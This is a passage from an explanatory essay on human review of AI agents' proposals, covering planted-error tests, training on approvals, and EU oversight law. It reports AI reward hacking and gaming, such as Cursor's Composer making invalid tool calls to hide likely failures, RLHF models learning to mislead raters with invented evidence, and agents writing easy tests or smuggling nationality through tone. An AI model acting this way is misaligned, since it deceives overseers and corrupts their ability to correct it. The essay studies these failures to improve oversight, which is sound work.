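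Detecting a decline takes more planted errors. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the share caught from 70% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need about 93 planted errors in each of the two periods. A manager who retrains someone for missing three errors out of five may be responding to bad luck.

Another option is to give many people one test each, as Anthropic did in its study of permission prompts. The 1,053 testers had a detection rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error of only about two percentage points, but this group rate can't be used to tell which testers were careful.

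Planting errors can also improve detection, because people miss more flaws when flaws are rare. The earlier reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.5, who treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad, caught 11% of flaws when 5% of proposals were flawed. Adding 11 planted errors to every 200 proposals would raise the flawed share to about 10%. If the reviewer used the best cutoff for that share, they would catch about 24% of both real and planted flaws and wrongly reject about two more sound proposals. This assumes the planted errors look like real ones.

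That assumption is hard to satisfy for bad goals. A programmer can easily plant a rounding error, but a convincing equivalent of the export script would need a hidden user and a believable reason for deletion. Reviewers might then become very good at finding rounding errors, which would raise the company's detection rate while its most harmful mistakes continued.

A company could also test whether people notice omissions by removing a needed task from the agent's list, then putting it back if nobody brings it up. This would be more useful to the gym team than another flawed suggestion, because it would show whether people still look for needed tasks themselves.

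### Adding an automated reviewer

Software can check every proposal without getting tired. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website, and found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of them before release.

That is a useful contribution, because these bugs had got past the checks in use at the time. Suppose people catch 60% of flaws and an automated reviewer catches a third of the rest. Together they catch

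1 − (0.4 × 2/3) = 73%

But people may relax once they know software is also checking. If they catch only 40% of errors and the software still finds a third of what they miss, the total falls back to 60% and the company catches no more errors than before. This is a realistic concern, since human review became less common as automated review spread at the software company with the growing number of pull requests.

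Anthropic's figure comes from the company's own review of known failures. The figure doesn't measure how many harmless changes the reviewer would have flagged, and developers soon ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. The company also describes the bugs as mistakes that its engineers missed, so it's unclear how well Claude finds mistakes in code that Claude wrote, which is now most of Anthropic's code.

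An agent and its checker can make the same mistake, especially if both use the same model or information. Ten automated reviewers that read only the gym company's code could all approve deleting the export script, and their agreement would make the deletion look safer than it is.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) is a Google DeepMind paper on how people and agents should hand work to each other. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*, it warns of a "cognitive monoculture", in which many agents depend on the same few models and one vulnerability can affect a large part of a network. The warning is about security, but shared blind spots would create a similar problem for review.

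Using a different model for the checker might help catch mistakes in reasoning, but for the export script it would help more to give the checker different information from the agent's. With access to the server's records, even a checker using the same model as the agent could see that someone runs the script every quarter.

DeepMind's researchers also propose handing over a task only if someone can verify the result, and otherwise splitting it into smaller parts. For the export script, the team would have to decide what counts as a harmless deletion before approving one.

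### Giving people some of the work back

Reviewers need to know the work well enough to disagree with the agent, but they may lose that knowledge if the agent does everything. Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which human operators become less prepared to step in as the machine does more.

DeepMind's paper suggests sometimes giving people tasks that an agent would otherwise do, so that they keep their skills. It also describes a risk to junior staff, because agents are most likely to take over the tasks that beginners learn from. It proposes giving each junior employee tasks that suit what they need to learn, and reducing the agent's help as they improve. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest that people regularly work without AI and switch between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.

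Neither paper tests how much practice is enough, but the time it would take is easier to estimate. If an agent handled 100 tasks a month and the company gave five of them back to people, at three hours each, practice would take 15 hours a month.

Berger and colleagues' results show why skill without AI can be valuable. For people who did poorly on their own, the procedure with a second person was 17 points more accurate than AI advice if that person was a strong performer, and slightly less accurate than AI advice if that person was a weak one. This shows that skilled people make better checkers, but not that occasional practice keeps them skilled.

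A developer who repairs an occasional bug practises coding, but reviewing the agent's Monday list also requires noticing what needs doing. The team could practise this one Monday a month by writing their own list of tasks before opening the agent's. Comparing the two lists would also let them estimate how many necessary tasks were missing from both.

### Who reviews, for how long, and for what reward

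To limit reviewers' fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks and shifts that divide long reviews among several people. The drop in blocked commands later in Anthropic's test sessions gives some reason to expect shorter sessions to help, but nobody tested a break. Changing reviewers can also create a problem, because the new person may not know why the team approved an earlier step.

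They also recommend that the person approving a proposal shouldn't benefit from its approval. This would remove one reason to approve it, but someone with no interest in the result may have no reason to check the proposal carefully and may not know enough to judge it. For the export script, the best reviewer would be an accountant, who would lose something if the team made a mistake.

Companies could also stop rewarding people for how much they produce. A target of doubling the number of merged pull requests gives developers a reason to approve quickly. Dropping the target might improve review more than adding another on-screen warning, but companies would have to accept less output, and the effect on errors is untested.

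### Will better tools or agents solve the problem?

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections to this kind of effort, including the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to read, while an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorise, often as part of a long plan. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Overseeing an agent is harder than using a search engine, but their evidence that people are already struggling is mostly self-reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing. Neither measures whether experienced reviewers learn to catch more of an agent's errors.

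Better explanations and records are part of the answer, but they are not enough. People may not read explanations closely, and can trust a system more just because it provides one. In the meal experiment, people who received explanations with the advice still followed most of its wrong ingredient choices. Explanations also won't help a reviewer who has three minutes and a target to meet.

The last objection is that human review will become unnecessary once agents reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on progress nobody has yet demonstrated, and that an agent serving several people will still face conflicting needs. Training agents on people's approvals may not help, because those approvals may be careless.

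Better agents would probably propose fewer flawed tasks, which would help even if reviewers didn't improve. But some flaws come from missing information rather than bad intentions or poor reasoning. An agent trying to do exactly what the gym company wanted could still delete the export script if nobody had told it about the accountants.

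## What happens when approvals are used to train the agent?

When the gym team approves a suggestion, that work goes ahead, but a company can also save the approval and train the agent on it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. If the reward comes from approvals, reviewers are also teaching the agent what to propose, perhaps without knowing it.

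Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its Tab feature this way. Tab predicts a developer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the developer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average

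0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. Cursor says that its newly trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and that developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Approval is a sensible reward for Tab because developers usually know what they were about to type. The gym team doesn't have that kind of knowledge about the export script.

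### Which way the reward pushes

Suppose the team approves sound proposals 95% of the time and flawed but persuasive ones 97% of the time. Under Cursor's formula, a sound proposal gets an average reward of 0.70 and a flawed but persuasive one gets 0.72. Training then favours the flawed proposals, even if nobody at the company wants this and the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

Reviewers usually do better than this overall. In the experiment on written reasons, even the students who only had to click, without writing a reason, accepted sound suggestions more often than flawed ones, so training on their decisions would favour sound suggestions on average. But training can still remove only the flaws that reviewers notice.

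Suppose that 5% of proposals are flawed at first. Most of these flaws are clumsy, and the team approves them half the time. One in ten is persuasive. In each round of training, the agent learns to imitate the approved proposals, in the proportions in which people approved them:

| Rounds of training | Clumsy flawed proposals | Persuasive flawed proposals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 0.5% | 93.0% |
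| 10 | Under 0.1% | 0.6% | 95.0% |
| 100 | 0% | 4.1% | 95.1% |
| 200 | 0% | 25% | 95.5% |

Training works very well for the first ten rounds, and a company that checked the results then would be right to call it a success. After that, flawed proposals slowly become more common again, now with flaws the team can't recognise. The approval rate rises throughout. Real training wouldn't follow these numbers, and an agent that learned to avoid clumsy flaws might also learn to avoid some persuasive ones.

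The reward can also make the agent's list less complete. The team wrongly rejected the suggestion to limit password attempts. If the agent learns that teams approve such suggestions only 20% of the time, making one earns −0.05 on average, while leaving it out earns 0. The agent then stops suggesting the limit, so the wrongful rejection leads to an error of omission in every later list.

### Rewarding more than a click

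A company can also reward an agent for what happens after the approval. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison run on real users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

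These signals can expose mistakes that people notice quickly. They wouldn't help with the export script, because the deletion would stay in place and nobody would complain until the end of March.

Composer also found ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid tool request, such as a badly formed command. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures didn't count. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written.

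Cursor fixed both problems, and Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users, because they want their work done. That is plausible for these two cases. The second problem showed up as a steep fall in editing. But a user who is persuaded by a bad proposal will approve it and be satisfied, so the same monitoring would record it as a success.

### A feedback loop, in theory

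The calculation above assumed that reviewers stayed equally good from round to round. Mitchell and colleagues argue that they could get worse, partly because of training. A tired reviewer approves a plan because its rationale is fluent, and the agent's developer trains on that approval as a success. The agent then produces more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easy to skim, so the next reviewer has less reason to stop and think, and that reviewer's approvals are even less useful as training data.

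Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop and don't report observing it in any real system. There is evidence for some parts of their argument. For example, Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session, and reviewers of Magentic-UI were more confident about wrong answers when they saw a checklist with green ticks. But neither study followed an agent and its reviewers through repeated training.

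Observing the loop would require measuring the share of errors people catch with each new version of an agent. Mitchell and colleagues also propose checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire. They would allow training on approvals only if someone audits the approvals against an independent measure of how well people review.

### Do models learn to mislead the people who rate them?

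The best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), is now mostly of historical interest. Wen, Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train two small language models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. RLHF usually trains a second model to predict people's ratings, then uses those predictions as the reward.

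For the questions, one version of the reward was based on judgments of similar answers and another on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, the reward came from passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

Then 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They didn't know whether an answer or program came from the model before or after training. The last two columns below cover only cases that both versions got wrong:

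| Task and reward | Change in approval rate | Wrong results accepted before training | Wrong results accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers and programs were hardly more correct than before. The students were still trying, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often.

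Two years later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading task. It cut passages of about 5,000 tokens to under 500 during training. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The model that supplied the reward was not given the passage, so it could favour a plausible argument but could not check it.

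Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model that could reason before answering, and full passages for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. When they shortened the passages again, the newer model learned very little, though its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on the setup, including the choice of model.

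The criticism has limits too. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and didn't have people judge the new answers. In the programming task, training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't test whether this explains the result. They report that the original researchers defended the missing information as realistic, because human raters often can't check everything either.

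The reading experiment is now weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it may be more relevant to the export script. Neither model had the information needed to tell a right answer from a wrong one, so training could improve little except the argument for an answer. The gym team and its agent are in much the same position if neither has heard from the accountants. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback, which is the kind the gym team gives when it clicks Start.

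### The case for training on approval

Training an agent on results is also risky. If a company rewards an agent for shrinking the codebase, the agent has a reason to delete the export script whether or not anyone would approve the deletion.

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed "approval-directed agents" as an alternative. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the highest-rated one. It would delete the script only if it expected the developer to approve of the deletion after careful thought.

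Christiano expected mistakes in this arrangement to be fairly mild. An overseer who gives careless ratings should get a careless agent, which is better than one that works hard towards the wrong goal. However, the agent can't act on a good idea if the overseer doesn't see its merits. A very capable agent might also find a proposal that persuades the overseer to approve something bad, so Christiano wanted overseers to become more capable along with the agents, for instance with help from AI.

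The words "at length" matter because a developer who thought about the deletion for a day would probably phone the accountants, while a team with half an hour to review eight proposals probably wouldn't. An agent trained on that team's decisions learns to predict its hurried answers.

### Paying for the tests before seeing the code

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a related idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward plus the rewards that follow. MONA leaves out the later rewards and puts the overseer's judgment in their place:

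- **Ordinary training:** reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps
- **MONA:** reward for this step + the overseer's estimate of how much it will help later

The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash agent solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote tests for the program, and an AI judge scored whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. The agent then wrote the program, and its score depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. The agent could cheat by writing correct but very easy tests, such as tests that all have the same answer.

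Suppose the judge gives both thorough tests and easy tests 0.9, but the program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones. Ordinary training adds the pass rate to the judge's score, so thorough tests get 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, easy tests get 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9, and the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA uses only the judge's score here, so both get 0.9 and the agent gains nothing by making the tests easy.

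Farquhar and colleagues trained agents ten times with each method, using the same scores. Agents trained the ordinary way earned more reward than those trained with MONA, but their programs did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. The setup was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer to leave training room to improve it.

MONA could be useful for an agent that proposes a task and then carries it out. Ordinary training would reward it for proposing work that is easy to finish and looks good afterwards. Under MONA, the reward for a proposal would depend only on what the reviewer thought of it when it was made.

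MONA doesn't solve the problem of persuasive but flawed proposals, though. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to convince the person rating an action that it will turn out well. If people approve 97% of persuasive flawed proposals and 95% of sound ones, MONA also rewards the flawed ones more. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise warns that a highly powerful agent could exploit approval feedback, and that short-sighted training reduces performance somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think better monitoring should come first.

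### How good the approval has to be

MONA moves the job of foresight from the training process to the overseer, so the agent can learn only as much foresight as the approvals contain. Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to produce them. These four run roughly from safest to least safe, with invented examples from the gym company:

| Question behind the approval | At the gym company | Weakness |
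|---|---|---|
| Would this step help me if I finished the job myself? | A developer approves only a cleanup they could complete | Rules out good plans that the developer couldn't carry out |
| Does this step look useful if the agent carries on? | A developer judges the proposal and its reasons | The agent can try to persuade the developer |
| What does a better predictor expect? | The team pays a consultant to assess the deletion | The consultant's aims may differ from the team's |
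| How did it turn out? | The team waits until the end of March | The agent can gain by making results look good, as in ordinary training |

Another experiment shows the danger of choosing the last option for the export script, even though the result would reveal the mistake. An agent had to rewrite a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the new text. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision.

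MONA's agent didn't use nationality when approval was based only on the rewritten text. The researchers then based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the text. The agent learned to pass on nationality through the tone of its summary, by describing the same finances more or less favourably.

Judging by results gives the overseer information that foresight lacks, but it also gives the agent a reason to influence those results. Farquhar and colleagues note that other researchers have proposed showing overseers simulated outcomes to stop models from flattering them. For future systems much more capable than people, Farquhar and colleagues prefer foresight, with other methods to catch individual bad steps. For a small company deleting old scripts, knowing what happened in March may well be worth the risk.

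Training on approvals can work even if the approvals contain some errors. Farquhar and colleagues also used a simple grid game in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole but can block a camera to score twice. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent could still do well without cheating if they let it plan a suitable number of steps ahead. But random errors are less of a problem than a consistent preference for persuasive proposals, which the agent can learn to exploit.

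In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried the same game with approval from a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. In the original researchers' data, agents with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while MONA agents with perfect approval never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with learned approval also never cheated, but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

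This was a small pilot, mostly with one run per setup. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and it failed at nearly everything, so it had little opportunity to cheat. Heath notes that longer training might make it competent or bring the cheating back.

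## When does the law count an approval as human oversight?

The EU's AI Act requires companies to build and use certain AI systems so that people can oversee them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts some decisions that a machine makes alone, so a company may need to show that a person really took part.

Neither law has much bearing on a list of coding tasks, so suppose instead that the gym chain opens branches in Dublin and uses an agent to propose which applicants to interview for trainer jobs. The agent reads 200 applications and lists eight people, and a manager approves the list.

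### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the AI Act's current text on human oversight. It covers "high-risk" systems, which people must be able to oversee effectively while the systems are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to do five things:

| Under Article 14 | For the manager in Dublin |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong | Know that the agent can't read scanned certificates |
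| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that it is easy to approve a tidy list too quickly |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a high score means a good trainer or a close match to the advertisement |
| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Interview someone the agent left out |
| Intervene or stop the system | Halt it before it sends rejection emails |

The manager must be able to do all of these things, but a manager who can do them could still approve the list unread. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this wouldn't be enough. They say that because the Act requires oversight to be effective, a measure meant to make people aware of automation bias has to actually do so. They see a considerable risk that companies will simply display a notice. In the experiment on written reasons, all the students saw a notice, and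 many still accepted flawed suggestions.

Article 14 describes automation bias as relying too much on a system's "output", which fits errors of commission better than errors of omission. A lawyer could argue that leaving a good applicant off a shortlist is part of the output. That argument would be harder to make about the failing backup, which the coding agent never looked at.

The article also doesn't mention the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier think this may reflect a choice to tolerate human error as long as people keep the power to decide. But the omission could encourage providers to make reviewers more doubtful of everything, for example by attaching warnings to sound results. In signal detection terms, that would lower the reviewer's cutoff for rejecting advice without improving their ability to tell good advice from bad. The manager could then wrongly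 strike a qualified applicant off the list.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Adding a second person made no measurable difference in Skitka's cockpit experiment, but those pairs worked together, whereas the Act requires separate checks.

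### Many workplace agents are not high-risk

Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of the AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two ways a system can qualify. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess. Or it can have a use that the Act lists, in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services.

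An agent that suggests deleting an export script fits neither description. The shortlisting agent in Dublin does fit one, because the draft covers tools that shortlist or rank applicants even if a person makes the final decision, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The list also includes systems that allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, so a small change to the coding agent, such as having it give each Monday task to whichever developer had been fastest in the past, might well make it high-risk under the Act.

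The classification of general-purpose agents is less clear. It depends on the use the provider intends. Under the draft, a provider that presents its system as suitable for almost anything counts as intending high-risk uses too, unless it consistently excludes them. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. On that reading, a general office agent could be high-risk even though the gym company uses it only for invoices.

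Adding a human approver doesn't remove a system's high-risk status. Arthur Cox, another law firm, explains that the Commission takes this view because a person's involvement doesn't change what the system is for. But McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes that human involvement can help a provider show that a system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work a person has already finished. Such systems may be exempt.

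Laux and Ruschemeier consider this exemption a gap in the law, because providers assess for themselves whether they qualify, and a tool meant only to support a decision can end up making it. If the exemption applies, none of Article 14 does, including the part about automation bias. An agent that proposes tasks acts before the person decides, so its provider could hardly claim that it improves finished human work, but might still argue that a list of suggestions is merely preparatory.

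### Not yet in force

Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products and safety components. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision.

Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If a provider replaces an agent's underlying model every few months, whether the agent is covered will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

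The guidance is also unfinished. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission has until August 2027 to publish final guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The draft isn't binding, and it leaves how to comply with the requirements, including human oversight, to later guidelines.

Companies that provide or use AI systems, including ordinary workplace agents, must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". Before July they had to ensure a sufficient level of it, as far as they could, but under the new text they don't have to guarantee any particular level for anyone. The gym company could probably meet this duty with a training session, and its team could still approve the deletion of the export script afterwards.

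### Who has to make oversight work

For high-risk systems, the Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it at work. The provider must design the system for oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it poses a serious risk.

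Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this division doesn't match the causes of automation bias. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for making people aware of the bias, but the deployer decides how many lists the manager reviews and affects how tired she is when she does it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty where they control the causes. The phrase "necessary support" gives some basis for this, since a manager who gets two minutes per list has little support.

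Proving that automation bias affected a decision would be difficult, because one bad approval is rarely enough evidence and recreating the review as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look at what the overseers had been told and how quickly they decided. A log showing that the manager approved eight names in four seconds would be good evidence that she didn't read the applications. If she took twenty minutes, the log would be weaker evidence that she did read them, because she might have been doing something else.

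A court would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example in which ten women and ten men apply for a job, and the system selects three women and four men. The provider has promised that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is only 75% of the men's, but selecting one more woman would have met the threshold. The overseer might reasonably consider the result fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't depend on the provider's threshold.

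*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the manager has a reject button and has completed her training. Planting errors would test whether she catches them, which is closer to what "effective" means.

### When a score becomes the decision

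Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on each decision.

The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant whom a lender then turned down. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low enough score led to refusal almost every time.

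The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in people's protection, because the lender might not know how the score was produced, and the agency, which did know, would not have to explain it. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment as looking at the whole process of granting a loan, so the lender's power to decide otherwise, even if real, doesn't settle whether the decision is automated. They conclude that a company could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

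By analogy, an agent's proposal could count as the decision if the person approving it relies on it heavily enough, but this isn't settled law. The judgment concerned a score that one company calculated and another used, and it didn't address a reviewer who examines every proposal carefully and agrees with nearly all of them. Article 22 also protects only people, so it doesn't apply to most of the gym team's Monday list, which concerns scripts.

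The analogy is more useful in Dublin. If the manager interviews everyone the agent suggests and no one else, the agent's list is much like SCHUFA's score. The analogy is even stronger for the 192 applicants left off the list. The manager may have thought hard about the eight names on it, but if nobody looked at the other applications, it is hard to see what part a person played in rejecting them.

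### Authority, information and time

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a decision still counts as solely automated if human oversight of it is only a token gesture. The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data.

The UK put a similar idea into law in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has said in its AI guidance that reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation, consider other factors, and not apply it routinely.

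The Dublin manager might easily pass the test of authority, because she can strike out any name. Information is a bigger problem. If the agent shows her only the eight applications it chose, she lacks relevant data, however carefully she reads them. If it shows her all 200, reading them at three minutes each would take ten hours, which is probably the work the company bought the agent to avoid. She could instead read a random 20 of the rejected applications in an hour. That would give her some idea of whether the agent was leaving out good people, but it wouldn't amount to a human decision about the other 172.

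### Fewer than one change in a hundred

Officials who can override an automated result may rarely do so. In 2014, Poland's job centres began using a computer-based questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could receive. Clerks could change the profile, but in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report for the digital rights group Panoptykon, Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz found that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. Poland later abandoned the system.

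Like a high approval rate, such a low override rate doesn't prove that the clerks were careless, but it does limit how many errors they can have corrected. Even if every change fixed a wrong profile,

*share of wrong profiles corrected* ≤ *share of profiles changed* ÷ *share of profiles that were wrong*

Taking the share changed as 1%, and with invented figures for the share that were wrong:

| Profiles that were wrong | Most that clerks could have corrected |
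|---|---|
| 1% | 100% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 20% | 5% |

So anyone who defends the clerks as an effective safeguard must also claim that the questionnaire was very rarely wrong. That would be a bold claim about a short questionnaire on someone's prospects of finding work, and there may be no agreed way to check it. Any company that knows its override rate and can estimate how often its agent is wrong can do the same calculation. The result is only an upper limit on the share of errors caught, since some overrides may themselves be mistakes.

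Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, a low override rate could matter even if the profiles were good, because it suggests that the automated result usually determines the outcome. A company with an excellent agent and careful reviewers might therefore struggle to show that its reviewers decide anything. It would need other evidence, such as the reviewers' notes on what they checked or cases they sent back for more information.

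### Does the reviewer just take the blame?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to bad advice from algorithms, override good advice, and often can't tell the two apart.

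If that is right, requiring human oversight can be worse than not requiring it. An agency that might have had to abandon a flawed system can keep it by promising that a person will check the results. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that built the system can blame the person who approved the result. In Poland, that would have been a clerk who had neither designed the questionnaire nor chosen to use it.

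A named approver arguably still has some value, even if she is poor at detecting errors. A rejected applicant can ask the manager to look again, and the manager can be made to explain her decision. Some errors are also obvious to anyone who looks, but nobody could act on them without the power to refuse. People sometimes use that power, as Claude Code's users do when they reject plans.

The AI Act also places its main duties on providers and deployers rather than on the individual reviewer, which partly answers the worry about blame. A company could still discipline the manager for approving a bad list, but whether she deserves it depends on what she could have done. Jovchevski and colleagues associate ignoring readily accessible evidence with negligence, but they don't extend this to people who had no reasonable chance to check. They discuss Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used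 to produce lists of potential targets in Gaza, and cite reports that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target. They argue that if the analysts had no time to verify a target, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system.

These replies justify keeping a person who can say no, but they don't answer Green's main complaint, that the person's presence is used to justify a flawed system. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and then to submit both claims to public review. Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of "effective" in Article 14 suggests a similar requirement, though without the public review. Under that reading, the gym chain might have to test the manager on applications where someone already knows which good candidates the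 agent missed. If she rarely noticed them, the company would have to change the review or stop using the agent to draw up the list.
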